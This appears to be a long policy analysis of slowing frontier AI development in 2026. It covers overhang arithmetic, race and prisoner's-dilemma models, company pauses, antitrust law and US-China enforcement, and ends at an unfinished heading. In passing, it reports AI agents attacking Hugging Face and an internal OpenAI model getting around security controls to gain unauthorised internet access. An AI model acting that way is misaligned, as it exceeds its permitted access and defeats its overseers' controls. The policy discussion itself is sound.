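At METR's central estimate, banning AI from research would slow progress by 40 per cent. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration at both ends, a ban would slow progress by 18 per cent at the low end and 53 per cent at the high end. These figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

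This dispute matters less for a compute budget. The budget would slow research whether the ideas came from employees or from models, because both need chips to run experiments. That is an argument for including a compute budget in any limit meant to gain time.

A waiting period would still have some value if the feedback were weak, because it would keep an untested model away from its successor's code with little burden on the company.

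### The compute-overhang objection

A compute overhang is a surplus of chips and methods that builds up under a limit and allows a sudden jump when the limit ends. AI Futures Project calls it "dry tinder". Suppose governments halt frontier training for twelve months. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in that time and training becomes three times as efficient, the first run afterwards could use

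2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times the effective compute

of the last run before the halt. The objection is that the delay would then disappear almost at once, and society would face a larger jump than any it had seen before.

This assumes that companies keep buying chips at the old rate. They might, because customers would still pay to use existing models. But frontier developers also buy chips for training, and a company that expected the halt to continue would have less reason to order more. A government could limit the supply of chips to make sure that purchases slowed.

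It also assumes that methods would improve just as quickly without frontier training. Under a halt that bans all research on company chips, researchers couldn't test new ideas at scale, though AI Futures Project expects people to keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Under a looser halt that stops only the largest runs, smaller experiments would continue, and AI models could help with them. If that help sped up research enough, efficiency might more than triple, which would make the overhang worse.

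| During a twelve-month halt | Effective compute available for the next run |
|---|---|
| Chips grow 2.5-fold and efficiency triples | 7.5 times |
| Chips grow 2.5-fold and efficiency improves at half the usual rate | 4.3 times |
| Chips don't grow and efficiency triples | 3 times |
| Chips don't grow and efficiency improves at half the usual rate | 1.7 times |

A third assumption is that the developer can put the whole surplus into one run. Many of the new chips would be serving customers, who would object to losing them. Training on a much larger cluster also brings engineering problems that a company usually solves by enlarging its clusters gradually.

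Even if all these assumptions hold, the overhang only returns the developer to its old path. Without the halt, the developer would also have had 7.5 times the effective compute after a year, and would already have used it to train several models. After the halt, it still has to complete a training run, which may take months. So an overhang can cancel much of a delay, but it would not normally make dangerous models arrive earlier than they would have without the halt. That could happen only if the halt led companies to collect more chips, or find better methods, than they otherwise would have.

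The size of the jump is the more serious problem. After a halt with no conditions on restarting, reviewers would face a single 7.5-fold increase. A developer that finished a model every two months would normally make the same increase in six steps of about 1.4 times each, and reviewers could learn something from each one.

The obvious remedy is to lift the limit gradually, but chips and methods keep improving in the meantime. If regulators let effective compute grow 7.5-fold a year, the surplus never shrinks. If they allow 15-fold growth, the surplus halves each year and takes almost three years to disappear, and during that time compute is multiplied each year by twice as much as before. Allowing less than 7.5-fold growth keeps the steps small but lets the surplus grow, so the halt in effect becomes a permanent rate limit. Anyone who proposes a temporary halt should therefore say what rule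 will follow it.

The problem is bigger for longer agreements. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock of chips would rise almost 100-fold in five years. *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Both sides would lose their surplus chips if the agreement collapsed, so neither could use them to race ahead.

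The threat would deter a country only if it believed the other side could and would carry it out. It would put at risk chips that hospitals and businesses depend on, and it would leave the improved methods intact. The group thinks such a mechanism matters less for a purely domestic limit, which it expects to gain at most a year or so because of foreign competition. A cap on chip production seems preferable where governments can agree on one, since it prevents the surplus instead of threatening to destroy it.

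### What researchers would do with the time

As one example of how a company might use a delay, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues while its next pretraining run was delayed by six weeks, The Straits Times reports. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were. Anthropic could have moved staff to security work without delaying the run, though persuading them to leave a project that was about to start would probably have been harder.

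Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to thezvi. The length of the pause would then depend on progress in both rather than on a fixed date. But alignment is harder to measure than security, and without an agreed test for it, nobody would know when to resume.

AI Futures Project would use the time partly to prepare for stricter limits. Governments could vet auditors, negotiate their access in advance and develop hardware that rival states could trust. Much of this work takes the same amount of time no matter how capable AI is, so an early delay is as useful for it as a late one.

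For alignment research, the group prefers a late delay, when AI can do more of the work. An early delay uses up political patience and part of a country's lead. Suppose a government can delay development for only 12 months in total. If it uses all 12 now, researchers get an extra year with today's models but no extra time with later models that might be able to take over their jobs.

But a government that waits may never act. It could change its mind, or its officials could still be arguing about whether companies had reached the Automated Coder milestone when those companies passed a more dangerous one. An early limit would set a precedent and give inspectors practice. It might even protect a country's lead if the alternative was to build powerful models before the country could stop foreign spies from stealing them.

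Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about aggressive slowing today. Some think it would clearly do more good than harm, and others think it would be neutral or slightly good. They all support a moderate trial now, which seems the right compromise because a trial uses up little of the available delay and inspectors need time to learn the job.

### The cost of delayed benefits

People who could have benefited from better AI will die during any long delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes these deaths seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about whether and when to have a dangerous operation. Each day of waiting adds a small risk of death, but a more skilful surgeon may become available.

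A rough calculation shows how much safer the operation would have to become. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all such deaths as soon as it arrived, but had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Launching it now would give each person a 90 per cent chance of reaching the benefits. After a one-year delay, the chance would be

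0.993 × (1 − the new risk)

which exceeds 90 per cent if the risk has fallen below about 9.4 per cent. A year is therefore worth waiting if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it from 10 per cent to about 3.5. If the initial risk were 75 per cent, as in AI Futures Project's example of unrestricted development, a one-year delay would have to reduce it by only about 0.2 points.

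The calculation favours speed, because it assumes that the benefits arrive immediately and leaves out future generations. Alexander gives only a 50 per cent chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90 per cent of those jobs. New treatments would also need trials and factories. But the calculation counts only deaths, and a delay would also prolong illness and poverty.

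Much of the benefit from AI doesn't depend on new frontier models. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and economic growth if companies built enough data centres. A limit that leaves existing models in use would preserve those gains, and could bring them sooner if companies moved chips from research to serving customers. But the more chips there are serving customers, the more companies could switch to training when the limit ends, unless the rules prevent it.

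## Can one company slow down alone?

A company that delays its next model bears the whole commercial cost, while everyone, including its rivals, shares any gain in safety. *Pacing the Frontier* describes a situation that Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. Whether Axios is right depends on how much a company gains by racing while others hold back, and on how soon the others would find out.

### Two developers, four outcomes

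Suppose developers A and B must each choose to slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A therefore races whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down. A fine of more than 2 for racing would help, because each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other company does.

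Suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because both companies think a model built in a hurry could ruin them along with everyone else. Each then prefers to slow down if the other does, and to race if the other races. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so A slows down if p is more than one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Good verification could be enough to get both companies to slow down, without any fine.

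Outsiders can't easily tell which of these games the companies are playing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's statement from June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company could say this in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since in the latter it would gain the most if its rivals believed it and slowed down first.

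### Why detection has to be fast

Companies make this choice repeatedly, so even in a prisoner's dilemma the fear of retaliation can hold them back. Suppose both slow down until one is caught racing, and then both race forever. Let δ be the weight a company places on the next period's payoff compared with this one's. If the other company detects a breach after one period, restraint is worthwhile when

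3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.5

If detection takes k periods, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. δ must then be at least 0.79 if detection takes three periods and at least 0.94 if it takes twelve.

The weight δ depends on the chance that the contest continues as well as on patience. If there is a 25 per cent chance in each period that someone gains a decisive lead and the contest ends, δ can't exceed 0.75. An agreement could then survive if inspectors took two periods to find a breach, which requires δ to be at least 0.71, but not if they took three. So a limit that inspectors can check within weeks may hold where one that takes a year to check would fail, even if inspectors would eventually find every breach in both cases.

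A bigger prize for racing alone also makes restraint harder. If that prize were 9, δ would have to be at least 0.75, even if racing were detected after one period. The prize probably grows as AI gets better at building its successors, so an agreement that holds today could break down later even if the companies' intentions don't change.

Inspectors also have to be accurate. If they wrongly report a breach in 5 per cent of periods and any report ends the agreement, the agreement has a 54 per cent chance of lasting twelve periods (0.95¹²). With a milder response, such as letting the other company speed up until the breach ends, a false report need not end the agreement.

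### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and the chance that its AI causes no disaster is s. Teams also have a level of enmity e. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

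Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. The trailing team can win only by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It therefore cuts its safety if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can be no safer than Δ/e without being overtaken, where Δ is its lead over its rival and e is how much it minds losing. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At e = 0.4 that chance falls to 50 per cent, and at e = 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. The same company may therefore be careful or reckless depending on how close its rival is and how much it minds losing.

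In the model, teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because they can see when the race is close. This complicates the case for verification. Inspectors should tell each company whether its rivals are complying, but it may be better not to reveal how advanced the rivals' unreleased models are.

Later work changed some of the assumptions. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) modelled a contest in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. In their model, only the strongest teams take part, so there are few companies to regulate. Naudé and Dimitri suggest using taxes and government purchasing to make the race less attractive. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) looked for conditions that favour cooperation. Besides trust, they listed four that correspond to numbers in the table: a higher payoff from joint restraint, a smaller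 loss from being the only one to slow down, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse result when everyone races.

The 2013 model assumes a single race with one winner, so it poorly describes companies that release a new AI model every few weeks. It is more useful for the period just before one company gains a decisive lead, if that ever happens, because retaliation would then come too late.

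### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This promise is much weaker, and it would not apply in a close race, where Armstrong and his co-authors would expect the most danger. But the old promise gave rivals no reason to slow down, because Anthropic would have paused whatever they did.

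Anthropic's June essay gave two arguments against pausing alone, both of which Felstead quotes. A unilateral pause would change which company leads without creating the public deliberation that is missing, and it could let the least cautious developers catch up. Suppose a careful company has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous capability first, with a 5 per cent risk of disaster if it does, and a careless rival would bring a 20 per cent risk if it got there first. The total risk is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 per cent. If a long pause cuts the careful company's chance of being first to 40 per cent, the total is at least 12 per cent, even if the pause makes its own model perfectly safe. A shorter delay that cuts the chance only to 55 per cent reduces the total if it lowers the company's own risk from 5 per cent to below about 3.6. So a company can reduce the total risk by slowing down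 alone, provided that the delay is short compared with its lead and it uses the time to make its model safer.

OpenAI's first pauses followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next Astra model, and slowed development more broadly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the August pause in deployment-focused training lasted two weeks and the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused again in September after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says the September pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and came "at a real competitive cost", but gives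 no figure.

Anthropic says that no incident prompted its six-week delay in pretraining, and that it will extend the delay if its safety and security work hasn't progressed enough by January. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

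A company that holds back its own models still has to compete with those its rivals release, and Google kept releasing them. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that Google claims the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google must have trained most of these models before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases don't show that Google sped up to take advantage of it.

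Amodei argues that a company can still influence its rivals by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers can have a similar effect. He admits that a company influences its rivals more when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

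In the payoff table, a good reputation raises the 0 for slowing down alone. If it rises to 1.5, A does better by slowing down than by racing when B races. But B still gets 5 by racing while A slows down, so A's example alone gives B no reason to follow. B would have a reason only if recruits and customers punished the company that races enough to bring the 5 below 3. The one clear case of imitation so far is OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators, which came soon after Anthropic's, though OpenAI then gave its evaluators much narrower access.

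### What outsiders can confirm

| Step | Visible from outside | Visible only from inside |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses | GPT-6 Astra came out in early September | Which training jobs stopped, and for how long |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI released other models in late September and November | Which work stopped, and what it cost |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Almost nothing until the model appears | The original schedule, and what the chips did instead |
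| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Whether a new model goes on sale | Whether a model was ready to release |

Complete logs would show an inspector when a training run began, but not whether the company had delayed it. A delay is measured from a planned date, and a company could have planned a date it was never going to meet, or described a shortage of chips as caution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did either, but outsiders would have more reason to believe a claimed delay if the company had filed its schedule with an auditor beforehand.

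The commercial cost is also hard to confirm. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. This suggests that investors expected little damage, but the evidence is weak because share prices respond to other news and Anthropic had been listed for less than a month.

Critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors, an outcome known as regulatory capture. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei responded to similar charges in August by saying that the effect depends on what the regulation contains. He said Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

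The charge of self-interest is more plausible against the laws Anthropic wants than against its own delay. A limit on everyone would help preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the limit began, whatever that company's motives. A company that delays its own model while Google releases four gives up part of its lead. It may get good publicity in return, but it could get that in ways that sacrifice less.

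### Promises that depend on others

A conditional promise protects a company from slowing down alone, but it can leave everyone waiting. If A promises to slow down once B has done so, and B promises the same about A, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. The promises need a common starting point, such as a date on which they all take effect if enough companies have signed. Anthropic's own requirements are that several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. It also says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

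OpenAI's charter has for years included a different conditional promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter suggests this might apply when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter doesn't define what counts as such a project, so nobody can say when OpenAI would have to act.

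Bores and the other state lawmakers called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" on 3 September, nine days before Amodei published his plan. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that companies should cooperate until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability. They addressed the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, though they still wanted legislation.

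Their letter leaves the companies to set the terms, including what happens when one of them breaks the agreement. If five companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to it for a year, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent. An agreement that ends at the first breach probably won't last, so this one would need a limited response to a single breach.

The companies did sign something together that month, but it doesn't limit their pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September carries the signatures of President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to:

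- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an independent outsider assess them too
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight

The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Six companies could therefore keep their word while following six different standards. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution made a similar point earlier that month in *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. She called voluntary auditing "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments.

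The accord could still help with a later rate limit. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. An outside auditor who already knows a company's systems could also check a waiting period much sooner than one starting from scratch. According to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

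### Would an agreement be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", regardless of their justification. A joint promise not to train or release models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

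The size of this effect depends on the design. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead examines four versions of this scheme.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
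| Companies sign a contract to pause | High | Competitors agree to restrict output |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor | Intermediate | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
| A law requires the pause | None | The companies are obeying the law |

Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. He also notes that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that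 make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. The fast detection that sustains restraint in the repeated game would therefore add to the companies' legal risk.

In September, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" of antitrust law "for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that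 Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saw no need for an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "safety collaboration" for different things. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks, but the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A 2014 statement by the antitrust agencies already reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq cautions that it doesn't necessarily cover coordinating the pace of development or the timing of releases. An exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information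 about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data, but not agree on how fast to go.

Companies can probably compare test results and warn each other about incidents without an antitrust exemption, as long as they don't share prices or product plans. They probably do need legal protection to agree on a minimum interval between models. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would currently challenge a described plan, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight, and it was written for companies that do research together, not for companies that agree to limit their research.

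Encouragement from politicians doesn't protect companies from antitrust law either. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that federal officials' tacit approval of oil companies' scheme did not give the companies immunity. States can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only through a clearly stated policy that the state itself actively supervises, and a letter from five legislators doesn't meet either requirement.

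A rate limit set by Congress would avoid the problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its rivals. Gomez's objection would also be weaker, since smaller companies and the public could help write the rule. A statute would bind even a company that refused to sign any agreement, which matters because a single company that keeps racing can change the best choice for all the others.

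## Can one country, or two, hold to a limit?

An act of Congress could bind every frontier developer in the United States, but not a developer in China. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, an American limit could last only until they caught up, or until Congress decided they were too close.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Analysts usually measure the American lead over China by the delay between comparable models. If an American model reaches a certain test score in March and a Chinese model first matches it in October, the lead is seven months. Finke uses an estimate of about seven months, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months. AI Futures Project puts the lead in raw capability at four to eight months. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according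 to Freedom Bunker.

These figures are fairly close, but analysts can compare only the models they can test. The gap between models still in internal use could be quite different. Chinese models may also do better on well-known tests than on real work if they learned from American models' answers.

The American lead may not last in any case. Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that it rests mainly on American companies' better access to computing power, which China is determined to match.

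### Would an American limit slow China too?

AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American AI development stopped. That is longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from using American methods and distilling American models (training on their answers). After a stop, Chinese companies would have no newer American models to copy.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let L be the American lead in months, and d the share of China's progress that depends on new American work. Suppose both countries now advance at the same pace. If the United States slows to a fraction u of that pace, China slows to (1 − d) + du and draws level after

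L / ((1 − d)(1 − u)) months

The table assumes a lead of six months.

| American pace | China draws level if it copies nothing | China draws level if half its progress depends on American work |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the old pace | 24 months | 48 months |
| Half the old pace | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete halt | 6 months | 12 months |

By the time China catches up, the United States has given up six months of progress in every row of the middle column and 12 months in every row of the last. The lead therefore allows a fixed amount of delay, L/(1 − d), which the United States can use up quickly with a halt or slowly with a milder limit. AI Futures Project's figures imply that d, the share of China's progress that depends on American work, is between a third and two thirds.

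A year may be an overestimate. Chinese developers could keep learning from American models and papers that were already public, and their own AI could speed up their research. The United States would also have to restart before its lead was gone. In the last row of the table, the lead shrinks by half a month every month. If a new training run takes five months, the United States has to start it within about seven months to stay ahead.

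Lifland has modelled how much of this time a waiting period would use. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by a median of about 3.5 to 5 months, or 29 to 42 per cent of a 12-month allowance. But if the lead is only four months and China doesn't depend on American work, the same wait could use up the whole lead.

A waiting period that covered only a developer's own research would also let Chinese customers use a new model for research before the developer could. American law can't forbid them to do so, but it can require the seller to refuse them. The export controls on Anthropic's models in the summer were a drastic version of such a requirement, because they cut off all foreign nationals, according to Goldstein.

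The risk of theft weakens the case for racing to build more powerful models. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a hostile state's spies, so China could get superhuman AI right after an American company built it. If companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, the United States might have a larger lead by the time models became that powerful. But a company that slowed down without improving its security would lose both its lead and its models.

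### What each side wants

President Trump told the November APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his name for AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements that needed watching. Before the trip, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences on AI even as they cooperated on its risks (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

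Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. In his November essay, he rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland, by contrast, thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about a deal. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

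Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere complained that a few powerful companies "based in one country" would decide how fast the technology advances, The Times of Israel reports. A Canadian or French company might have to follow a limit it had no part in setting. Freedom Bunker raises a different objection, mocking the idea that China would also legislate a speed limit.

President Xi Jinping has endorsed human control of AI but not a slower pace of development. According to the state news agency Xinhua, he told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Goldstein suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to blunt the American advantage. Chinese officials could reasonably say that an American plan to cooperate on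 safety while keeping advanced chips out of China is largely an attempt to preserve that advantage.

### Why a speed limit is harder to agree than a ban

Amodei ranks four possible agreements from easiest to hardest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
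- a substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development, or a pause

A government gives up very little by forbidding companies to help terrorists make a virus, and the ban still benefits it even if the other government breaks its promise. But under a speed limit, the side that cheats may gain the lead. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

The two sides would also disagree about what limit is fair. A speed limit would favour the leader. If both countries halved their pace, a six-month American lead would become a 12-month lead, because China would take twice as long to cover the same distance. A ceiling at the current American level would instead favour China by letting it catch up. Negotiators might therefore have to combine the two, for example by letting China advance faster until the gap closed to three months.

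Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a country with enough missiles to retaliate gains little from having more, while a country ahead in AI may be able to use its models to get further ahead.

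Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

### What the talks have produced

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The Chinese State Council confirmed the arrangement the next day but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to both texts, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither text mentions a limit on training.

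Bessent said the talks were also meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that Trump did not specify what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a notable change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win.

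The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has sketched a path to a full agreement in its *Summary*. The two countries would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but neither government has announced the chip tracking that a later limit would depend on.

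### Enforcement under the MIRI draft

The United States and China would run the coalition's executive council, which would decide by consensus. Other countries could join the coalition, and the council could admit powerful ones as council members. A technical body would handle the monitoring and update the thresholds.

A member that suspected another country of a violation could send an inquiry, and that country would have five days to respond. The member could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Once the council approved, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed in a day, but it could delete a model. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

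If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. A veto would make the other side more suspicious without producing any evidence.

The draft therefore also lets members act on their own. If they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, they could impose trade restrictions, freeze assets and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work had stopped. The council would review whether the force was necessary and proportionate.

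This threat is more credible against a small country than against China or the United States, since an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war far worse than many violations. If one of those two broke the limit, the other would probably impose sanctions and stop observing the limit itself. Finke mentions proposals for a less violent option, in which each side holds a digital key that the other's AI chips need to keep running. Either side could stop the other's development by withholding its key, but engineers would first have to build hardware that both sides trusted.

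### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, a US-China agreement would hold only until the next most capable country caught up, probably in a couple of years. MIRI answers this objection by arguing that not every country has to join, because a coalition can deter and detect violations elsewhere if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The coalition could offer its members security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses, and put pressure on other countries through export controls, sanctions and visa bans.

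A developer might also move to a country that had not joined. Its researchers could leave within weeks, but they would need somewhere to train models. Building a frontier data centre has taken at least four months, and Finke puts the fastest planned time for a gigawatt site at 12 months. Renting existing chips would be quicker. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. A limit should cover all three by prohibiting companies from directing a forbidden run anywhere, workers from taking part in one, and data centres from hosting one.

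Trump has said he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He wants them built in the United States, but such a ban would also make it harder for those companies to escape an American limit. It would not stop a foreign investor from building a data centre and hiring their former staff.

Outside countries can skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The MIRI draft would forbid members to use more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train a model. That much computation takes about six months on 16 of the chips in the earlier examples, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, but only three days on 1,000. Export controls would do little about a country that already had 1,000 chips, so inspectors would have to find the chips or persuade their owner to register them.

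Export controls can also lengthen the delay possible under a purely American limit. If they cut China's independent progress from 50 to 40 per cent of the American pace, a six-month lead would allow 15 months of delay instead of 12. VOA reports that the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence, and in November Trump said he wanted to sell only "older chips", adding that China would make its own if it couldn't buy them. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad that they aren't allowed to import. Amodei would therefore also limit China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

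The United States would be putting pressure on China, the country whose cooperation it most needed. China has little reason to accept a speed limit that locks in an American lead while export controls keep widening it. The United States could offer to relax the controls in steps as China opened its data centres to inspectors, so that any new chips went only to monitored sites.

### How a limit should end

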